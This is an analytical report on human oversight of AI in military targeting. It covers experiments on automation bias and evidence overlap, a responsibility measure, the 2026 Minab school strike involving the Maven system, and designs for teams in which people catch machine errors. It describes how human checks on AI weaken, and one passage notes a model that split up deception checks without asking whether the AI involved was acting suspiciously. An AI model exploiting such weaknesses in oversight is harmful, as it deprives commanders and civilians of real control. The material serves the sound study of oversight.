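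Help from the AI made people less useful as a check on it. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the loss. When people reviewed detailed unsafe plans, they were right 81.2% of the time with Sonnet's candidates and 89.7% without them. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of this.

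AI help can make people's mistakes less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, a score for shared errors was 25.7 with AI help during the task and 47.1 with none. Majority voting also improved accuracy more in the group with help.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

These failures can occur even when each partner knows how reliable its own answers are. A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the answer is yes, so that 80% of the cases it gives an 80% chance turn out to be yes. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered fixed rules that turn the judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They proved that unless such a rule essentially always follows the same judge, it will do worse in some situations than the least accurate judge.

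Their proof constructs such situations. Here is one with two judges and 100 trucks, where the team follows whoever is more confident:

| Trucks | Launcher? | Analyst's estimate | Software's estimate | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 40% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| 24 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 6 | No | 80% | 40% | Yes (wrong) |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 40% | Yes |
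| 24 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | No | 0% | 0% | No |

The analyst and the software are both calibrated. For example, the analyst gives ten trucks a 40% chance of carrying a launcher, and four of them do. The analyst gives another 30 trucks an 80% chance, and 24 of them do. The analyst and the software each get 90 trucks right, but the team gets only 88. Averaging their probabilities also gets 88 right.

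The rule fails because it doesn't account for what one judge's doubt reveals about the other's estimate. The software gives 30 trucks an 80% chance of carrying launchers. The analyst is certain about the 24 that do and doubtful about the six that don't, so among these trucks the analyst's doubt always means the software is wrong. A staff that had recorded both estimates for similar trucks would notice this pattern and classify all 100 trucks correctly.

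The theorem shows that such situations exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Peng and colleagues find that other methods can succeed if the judgements are independent or if there is data on how the judges' answers relate to the truth. Steyvers and colleagues used such data to combine people's answers with those of image classifiers. In war, this data may go out of date whenever the enemy changes its methods.

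One arrangement is safe without either. One judge decides unless the other is completely certain, as with automated line calls in tennis. But this is safe only if that certainty is justified every time, and a good decoy can make a judge certain and wrong.

### Evidence that people count twice

In most systems, a person rather than a formula combines the machine's answer with their own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats the machine's advice as independent evidence, even though the person and the machine have used some of the same information.

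In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. The same arithmetic applies to an analyst and a program searching for launchers among trucks. If they look at the same picture and always flag the same trucks, the second flag adds nothing, and an officer should put the chance of a launcher at 6.5%, not 83%.

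The full model measures evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let *a* be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, *h* that of the person's own evidence and *m* that of the machine's. Let *q* be the overlap, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. If *T* = *a* + *h* + *m*, the expected squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

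*1/T + 2qm/T²*

The second term is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears when *q* is zero. The person alone has an error of 1/(*a* + *h*) and the machine alone 1/(*a* + *m*). Suppose *a* and *h* are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the machine's evidence:

| Precision of machine's evidence | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice, ignoring overlap | Person with advice, allowing for overlap |
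|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Advice from the weakest machine makes this person slightly worse. When person and machine are equally good, the pair beats both. The strongest machine does better alone than with a person who ignores the overlap, but pairing it with a person who allowed for the overlap would still improve the result. Even weak advice helps when the overlap is below one half. When it is above three-quarters, on these figures, a person who ignores the overlap and takes advice never beats the better partner working alone.

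Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, the machine alone will eventually do best unless people learn to use its advice better. They expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as long as the machine draws on the same sources. A scout watching the truck from a nearby hill would probably overlap with the software much less than an analyst looking at the same drone picture, so the scout might be a better partner even if less skilled at reading images.

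### When people overrule the machine

The model assumes that people give advice too much weight, but they can also give it too little. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a team that gives the shared answer whenever the person and the machine agree. Such a team beats both partners exactly when two conditions hold: the person is right more often than wrong in the cases where the team sides with the person against the machine, and the same is true of the machine in the cases where the team sides with it against the person. This is little more than arithmetic, but an army can check both conditions by counting how often each partner was right in those cases.

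They applied this to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, doctors with AI were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone, and in all three the doctors alone had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors alone, and doctors who kept their own diagnosis against its advice were wrong more often than right. With knee scans, doctors rejected wrong advice and kept a correct diagnosis 202 times, but rejected correct advice and kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times. Their final diagnoses were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

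Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in the knee-scan counts, doctors lost far more by ignoring the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice. They switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one only 21 times.

This seems to conflict with the result from Shi and colleagues, whose participants corrected fewer of the model's errors when they had its help. The order may explain the difference, since the doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, while Shi's participants saw the model's candidates before they answered.

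### Doctors and language models that did better together

The strongest evidence for mixed teams comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients, 40,762 diagnoses by doctors and the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each doctor gave one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model gave a ranked list of five. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the accuracy of its source. The group's list ranked the diagnoses by total points. The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

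Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, groups of doctors alone and groups of models alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, but adding even one doctor improved the result.

When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Even the model with the fewest misses left it out in 34% of cases, so a doctor could have corrected any of the models in at least a tenth of all cases. The two 2026 experiments found about as much room for improvement, so the medical study probably succeeded because it achieved more of the possible improvement.

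Several things may have helped. The doctors answered without seeing the models' answers, and a formula with learned weights combined both sets of answers. The pooled list could keep candidates from both sources, whereas the rules in the 2026 experiments had to choose one source for each question. Because diagnosis has many possible wrong answers, agreement on a disease is better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer. The 2026 experiments also used members of the public rather than doctors. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

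The models are now old, and a stronger model leaves fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct. The groups were also simulated by combining separate answers. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an account by Science of Intelligence, a research institute involved in the work, cautions that written cases are not real patients.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared independent answers with AI advice more directly, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten data sets. In their method, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall. It did not always beat the AI alone, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

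The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with the AI in these cases adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with it in 71% of these disputes. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

### Whether these results would hold in combat

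All these tasks had answers that researchers could check. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a team can establish complementarity only once it knows the correct answers. Past success does not show whether the advantage will survive a change in the data or the people. War makes checking harder, because a force that decides not to strike a truck may never learn what the truck was carrying.

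The advantage of independent answers over advice also depends on how often the machine is right. In the data Berger and colleagues used, the AI was right 77% of the time. Their method did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.89 points worse when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear at an AI accuracy of about 53%. At 40%, the accuracy of the hypothetical System A in new conditions, their method would do about three points worse than advice.

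But advice would also do more harm in those conditions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates. If an enemy cut Sonnet's accuracy from 65% to 40%, and people stayed as accurate as before both on the questions Sonnet got right and on those it got wrong, unaided people would be right about 53% of the time and people with its help about 46%. In Berger and colleagues' data, too, when the AI was wrong, people without advice did best. An independent person is therefore most useful when the machine is failing, and a test in which the machine does well understates that value.

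Few studies have tested unfamiliar conditions. Shi and colleagues left two of their eight sets of questions out of the data they used to fit their rules, so that they could test the rules on new kinds of task. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors gained most from an AI agent on extremely rare diseases, where they had been least accurate alone, although they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. A rare disease is only partly comparable to a new enemy tactic, because a model may have learned about the disease from the medical literature even if it is new to the doctor. A new decoy may be unfamiliar to both the analyst and the software.

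None of these experiments included an opponent who studied the team and adapted. In the 2024 review, combinations did well on tasks where people were better than the AI, which offers some hope because an enemy who defeats the software could create that situation. But the review compared tasks on which either people or the AI were better overall. In combat, the software might work for months and then suddenly fail, while a crew used to relying on it continued to follow it. Organisers could measure how long a crew takes to notice by secretly degrading the software halfway through an exercise.

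## Whether the person who approves a strike is really deciding

A crew that has grown used to following its software can approve every strike and still have almost no effect on which strikes happen. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to such decisions.

### The person's share of the outcome

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone, from causal responsibility, how much that person actually influences what happens. An officer who must approve every strike has heavy role responsibility, but may have so little influence that they are there mainly to absorb blame.

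The measure is based on entropy, which is how information theory expresses uncertainty. If the probability of a strike is *p*, the entropy is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

This is 1 when a strike is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* what the force finally does. *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the strike before anyone knows the recommendation, and *H(Z|Y)* is the average uncertainty that remains once they know it. The person's share is

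*H(Z|Y) / H(Z)*

If the recommendation always reveals what the force will do, the share is 0. If it reveals nothing, the share is 1.

Suppose software recommends striking half of the vehicles it examines, and an officer reverses 5% of its recommendations at random, in both directions. The force still strikes half the vehicles, so *H(Z)* is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation is unsure only whether this is one of the 5%, and the entropy of a 5% chance is 0.286. The officer's share is therefore about 29%. Other rates of reversal give these shares:

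| Recommendations the officer reverses | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

An officer who decides on each vehicle by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, while one who always does the opposite of what the software recommends gets zero, because the recommendation still predicts the officer's decision perfectly.

The measure also counts random reversals as much as good ones. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. One officer reverses only the wrong recommendations, and all of them, so the force makes no mistakes. Another reverses 5% at random, so the force is right 90.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the software alone. Both officers have a share of 29%. The measure can show that a person affects the outcome, but an army needs cases with known answers to find out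 whether the person improves it.

Because the share is an average, it gives little weight to a rare but important refusal. An officer who follows the software on 999 of 1,000 vehicles and stops one strike, on an ambulance, has a share of about 1%.

The calculation also has to include the vehicles that the software passed over. On a list of only recommended targets, the recommendation is always the same, so it can't predict which ones the officer will approve. Even an officer who rejects only 1% of the list would then score 100%.

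### Why a sensible person might defer

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person decides whether to engage. The person in their model is rational, knows how reliable the machine is and has some evidence that the machine does not use. They describe the skill of both the person and the machine by sensitivity, which is how far apart the readings for targets and non-targets are, relative to their scatter.

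The person's share fell below 20% when the machine's sensitivity was more than double the person's, and was close to zero when it was more than triple. When the two were equally skilled, the person's share was 40% to 80%. It was higher when both were poor, because the machine's advice was then of little use.

The person in the model follows the machine because that is the best use of the evidence, so a low share does not prove that the person was lazy or intimidated. Real officers will have more reason to follow the machine as machines improve. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They think armies will have to choose between removing the person and limiting the automation, since otherwise people may be kept there only to satisfy a regulation.

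They found, however, that the person relied less on the machine, even when it was three times as sensitive, if the person and the machine's designers placed very different values on outcomes such as hitting a civilian by mistake. When their thresholds for striking differed by more than a factor of ten, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An officer who cares much more about civilians than the designers did can therefore have a real effect without being better at recognising targets. By the designers' standards, though, some of this officer's refusals would be mistakes.

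The model gives the same result whether the person is in the loop or on it, because the person sees the same information either way. But the model leaves out time, which matters because hesitation prevents a strike when the person is in the loop and lets it go ahead when they are on it.

### When people follow wrong advice

Real people do not weigh advice as well as the person in this model. Some show automation bias, and others show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. For example, the doctors who read knee scans lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

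Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI aid. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern from research showing that beginners often overestimate how well they understand something.

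The study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone, so it does not establish that a short course on AI could make operators worse. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the participants. But nobody dies when a survey participant is wrong, and other research suggests that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise.

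In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school compared how well people reasoned with an accurate AI assistant and with a faulty one. Their three experiments included more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). People did much better with the accurate assistant. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.81, which is about the gap between getting 70% of answers right and getting 31% right. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had led them into errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

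The second experiment added a time limit. Time pressure made people less accurate. An accurate assistant made up for some of the loss, while a faulty one still lowered accuracy. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in the *Stanford Daily*, reports that the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of people following a faulty AI instead of overriding it. If the odds tripled, someone who had followed wrong advice 75% of the time would follow it 90% of the time.

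Time pressure makes good software more valuable, so a staff that speeds up its decisions may see better results for months. But the same pressure makes the staff less likely to notice when the software goes wrong.

In the third experiment, people earned money for correct answers and received feedback on every answer. This changed how well they did overall, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. Officers rarely get such prompt feedback. They may not learn for weeks, or ever, whether a strike hit the right target.

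People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, as were those who enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on reasoning tests. An army could therefore choose strike approvers who resist bad advice. This use of human variability differs from the first view's, because the army would want all its approvers to share that resistance.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification of friendly aircraft. But people failed too, and the organisation's established practice favoured the automated settings. An operator who doubted the machine would have had to go against the way the unit normally worked, so selection alone would not have been enough.

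### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. These figures come from The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former American officials. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

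The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard Corps facility. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted buildings.

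An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, staff reviewed the building again in later years and still did not update its entry. The Free Press Journal mentions an earlier finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age should have shown the walls and the football pitch, so either the images were older or someone misread them.

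Staff may have had one more chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, this part of the failure was the reverse of automation bias, because people skipped a check that the software had prompted them to make.

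*AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times article that also draws on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, but that would be right only if one person approved every target in turn during that day. A staff can check many targets at once, and can do so long before a war starts. The school had been visible from space for years, so the rush explains only part of the failure.

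A UN fact-finding mission concluded on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission judged that the United States was reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target. These findings concern checks that people could have made, not the unpredictable behavior of a learning machine, which would raise the problem of the responsibility gap.

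### What Maven did, and what nobody has established

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, played a large part in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its work at a Palantir conference in March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the American unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran on Anthropic's model Claude and also helped generate and prioritise targets.

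It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Gupta reports that a former senior defence official warned the *Washington Post* against assuming it had, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

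News reports also disagree about how much the software was to blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people, and called the early speculation about AI wrong. In September, Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. These accounts could both be true, because people failed to correct the database and others may have assumed that the software would flag the error.

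Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike became public, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, and that some staff may have been relying on Maven to do it when it wasn't set up to.

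To judge whether the approval was a real decision, an investigator would need to know what the approving officer saw, whether the screen showed how old the intelligence was, how long the officer looked, and whether anyone could have delayed the strike to ask for a new image. The public has no official answers. More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Associated Press, 2026). In October, officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

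The records of some strikes may not show whether AI was involved. According to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an advocacy piece (Hehir, 2026), the Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. Without a record of what the machine recommended, nobody can calculate the person's share of the outcome or learn whether the person or the machine made the mistake.

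Even a careful officer might have approved the strike on Minab if they had only the main database entry. A second reading of the same outdated record adds no evidence, however independent-minded the reader is. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had different evidence, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The same was true of Commander Carlson's correct judgement of the Iranian airliner in 1988. The Minab case therefore gives some support to the first view, that people can catch what a system misses, but only where their observations can affect the decision.

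### Approval without control

Members of Congress heard a general version of this concern on 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission's announcement. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio reports that the witnesses doubted human approval is enough and warned that targeting may move faster than people can verify the targets.

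The warning describes the opening day of the Iran campaign well but fits Minab less closely, because the building's entry had been wrong for years before anyone had to hurry. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so those at the hearing could not compare the warning with the military's own account of how its staff check targets.

A person may also lose control of the decision before approving a strike. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. An officer with an hour to study five proposed targets may choose carefully among them without learning of a sixth option, such as waiting for a better image.

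### When a person can really refuse

The same article argues that armies should redesign human oversight instead of abandoning it. Current reviews suit decisions made at human speed, and nobody should expect them to work unchanged at a thousand strikes a day. The reply to the critics is that approval can be a real decision if the person has enough time, their own evidence and the authority to refuse.

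There is some evidence for each condition. People recognised far more objects in unusual positions when they had more time to look. Doctors who made their diagnoses independently improved on the language models' results, which supports the condition about information. Douer and Meyer's model also supports it, because a person in the model has a substantial share of the responsibility only when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information.

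The F-15E crew who spared the Serbian church in 1999 are the best example of authority, because the weapons officer could steer the weapon away without asking anyone. A few seconds were enough because the evidence was plain and refusing was easy. The people who reviewed the Minab site had years, but the process gave no one both the evidence and the authority to remove the target. Giving an officer more time would therefore do little good by itself.

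This evidence comes from separate tasks and a single incident. None of these experiments gave officers all three protections and measured whether the officers stopped more wrongful strikes. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is also a reason for caution, because a faulty assistant still misled people who had money at stake and knew how they were doing.

Giving officers time to review each target need not slow a campaign down much. If an officer spends 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work takes 500 hours, which 63 officers could finish in one eight-hour shift. That is a modest number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time for such a review, but officers can check schools and other fixed buildings in peacetime.

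Some refusals depend more on judgement than on checking facts. War on the Rocks explains that, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. In its example, a commander responsible for many deaths is also in secret talks that could lead to a ceasefire. He is in a compound near a major cultural site and is about to leave for an unknown location. Software could estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and remind the staff of the talks, but someone still has to decide whether killing him is worth losing a possible ceasefire.

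Whatever protections an army adopts, it can look for signs that its officers are not using them. If testing shows that 1% of the targets the software recommends are wrong, and officers have approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, about ten of those approvals were probably mistakes.

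## How to design a team whose members cover each other's mistakes

An officer with time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse can stop a bad strike. To catch mistakes regularly, a force must also decide who judges which cases, and when people and software are given each other's answers. Researchers have tested three such choices in experiments: recording a person's judgement before showing the machine's, training software on the cases people get wrong, and sending people the cases where the software is likely to be wrong. Support for choosing operators whose errors differ, and for having crews set limits before a mission, comes mainly from argument and naval practice.

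### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who sees the software's answer first may drift towards it. If the analyst answers first, the two answers stay independent, so a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the software's answers along with the X-ray. Others recorded their own answers before seeing the software's, and could then revise them. A red triangle marked every finding that the software rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those rated just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Findings just below and just above 60% were almost equally likely,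 so the triangle itself probably caused much of the jump from 20% to 48%.

On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first were right more often when the software was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points when the software is right 94% of the time, as it was in this study, and raises it by about the same amount if an enemy cuts that share to 40%.

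Judging an X-ray before seeing the software's answer took no extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the software's. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The person who gave the first answer is therefore a poor choice to settle a disagreement. Berger and colleagues had better results when a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled disagreements.

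People facing an unfamiliar problem may be more willing to change their minds. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to provoke a wrong first answer. People without help got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49%. A third group could answer alone before consulting it. Their score rose from 38% to 67%, and they asked about twice as many questions as the second group. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so consulting it more could only help. The experiment suggests that people who answer first make better use of good advice, but it didn't test whether they notice when advice is wrong.

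*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises wider research showing that, in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the machine's reasoning. Explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. However, in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three interventions meant to make people think first failed, especially with participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging whether someone is dangerous resembles a targeting decision more than solving a puzzle does, so an army should test the method on its own officers before relying on it.

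### Training software on the cases people get wrong

Developers usually train a model to make as few mistakes as possible by itself. If people will handle some of the cases, this wastes effort on cases those people would have got right anyway. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) proposed training the model to minimize the team's mistakes instead.

The training data contain the right answer to each case and the answer a person gave. The software learns how to classify cases and when to ask a person, which carries a fixed penalty. When it is likely to ask, its own answer hardly affects its training score, so it learns mainly to classify the cases it will decide itself. These tend to be the ones people find hard.

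They tried this on 127 microscope slides that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors were on just 10% of the slides (about 13), and two visual features were enough to identify this group. A model trained in the usual way was wrong on 29% of these slides, while the model trained for the team got them all right. In exchange, the team model made more mistakes on slides that pathologists almost never got wrong. The improvement on the hard group amounts to only around four slides, and the combined penalty for errors and for asking people fell by only 2%.

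The gains were larger on a second task, sorting pictures of galaxies, where training for the team cut the combined loss by an average of 39% for the simplest models and 9% for larger ones. On the cancer slides, the average gain for the largest models was close to zero, but it grew when missing a cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. A model that can learn nearly everything has little to gain from specializing, so the method may suit a small model that has to fit on a drone better than a large one in a headquarters.

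The method is also most dangerous on a drone. On one class of galaxies, the model trained for the team made more mistakes than the ordinary model when working alone, but fewer when it could ask people. If an enemy jams the link to a drone trained this way, the drone has to rely on a model that does poorly on the cases its operators handled well. It would need a second, ordinary model to switch to. The developers also train the model on the answers of particular operators, so the benefit would be smaller with a new crew that has different weaknesses.

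Later work has focused more on dividing cases between people and software. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lee and Tok on delegating cases according to uncertainty. They also describe 2025 work by Jain and colleagues, who achieved complementarity in fact-checking by combining this kind of division with help designed for the task. Simply showing people the model's output was often ineffective.

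### Sending people the right cases

Asking a person whenever the model's confidence was low gained almost nothing in the 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues, because the questions that were hard for the model were hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where the model's confidence was lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. A useful rule would identify the questions that the model gets wrong and people get right.

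Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on these questions. One, showing people the model's two most likely answers with reasons, raised their accuracy to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

They also had the model break each question into smaller ones and pass the doubtful parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve on questions about deception. For the deception questions, the model divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never asked whether the AI taking part was behaving suspiciously. There were only about 15 questions of each kind, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the failure on deception matters for targeting,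 because software could divide the check on a truck into questions about its type, position and speed, and never ask anyone whether it is a decoy.

The software's past record on similar cases may be a better signal than its confidence. Wilder and colleagues used two features to find most of the pathologists' errors, and the same approach could reveal where software fails. Disagreement between different kinds of sensors may be another better signal. Xu and colleagues suggest reading a model's internal activity for signs that it is confidently wrong, but they did not test this.

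A force should also have people check a random sample of the software's confident answers. Suppose 1% of these answers are normally wrong, and a new decoy raises this to 20%. A sample of 20 would then contain at least one mistake 99% of the time, up from 18%. If the reviewers can recognise the mistakes, they will find out about the decoy even though the software's confidence hasn't changed.

People who step in only occasionally need time to adjust. Gupta describes Stanford research in which drivers who took back control from an automated car took a measurable time to steer safely. An analyst who is asked to check one doubtful truck an hour may have a similar problem.

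### Choosing operators whose errors differ

An army that wants operators to catch its models' mistakes can test candidates on images that the models get wrong. Suppose the models all miss the same 100 vehicles. Candidate A finds 40 of them. Candidate B finds 35, including 30 that A found, and Candidate C finds 25, including five that A found. Together, A and B find 45 vehicles, while A and C find 60. C is the weakest candidate but the best partner for A, as long as C does not raise many more false alarms. The army could not identify the best partner from error consistency alone. It should repeat the test with new images, because some of the difference will be luck.

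None of the experiments described so far chose operators this way and then measured the team. The main support for hiring varied people comes from studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reviews these studies. The organisations hire people with non-traditional training and rotate staff between jobs, so that someone can offer a second explanation of a strange reading. Because this causes arguments, they also value people who get on with others. The studies covered organisations that already had good records, so they cannot show how much the varied hiring contributed to those records.

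Planners can test a crew in a simulated mission only if the simulated operators vary as real ones do. Suppose a ship's operator has 20 seconds to identify an aircraft and takes 15 on average. If every simulated operator takes exactly 15 seconds, no identification is late. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, about 16% are late. Part of that spread comes from each person having better and worse days, so choosing operators can't remove it. The US Army Research Laboratory proposed weighting people by their current state to address this part.

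### Setting limits before the mission

A ship's crew can pool its judgements before it sails, but not in the seconds before a missile arrives. On Aegis ships, a doctrine review board, which Feldman and colleagues call a "diverse mix" of ranks, reviews every aspect of the coming mission and then prepares packages of automatic behaviour. For example, a package might let the system fire by itself only at objects that exceed a certain speed and approach from a certain direction.

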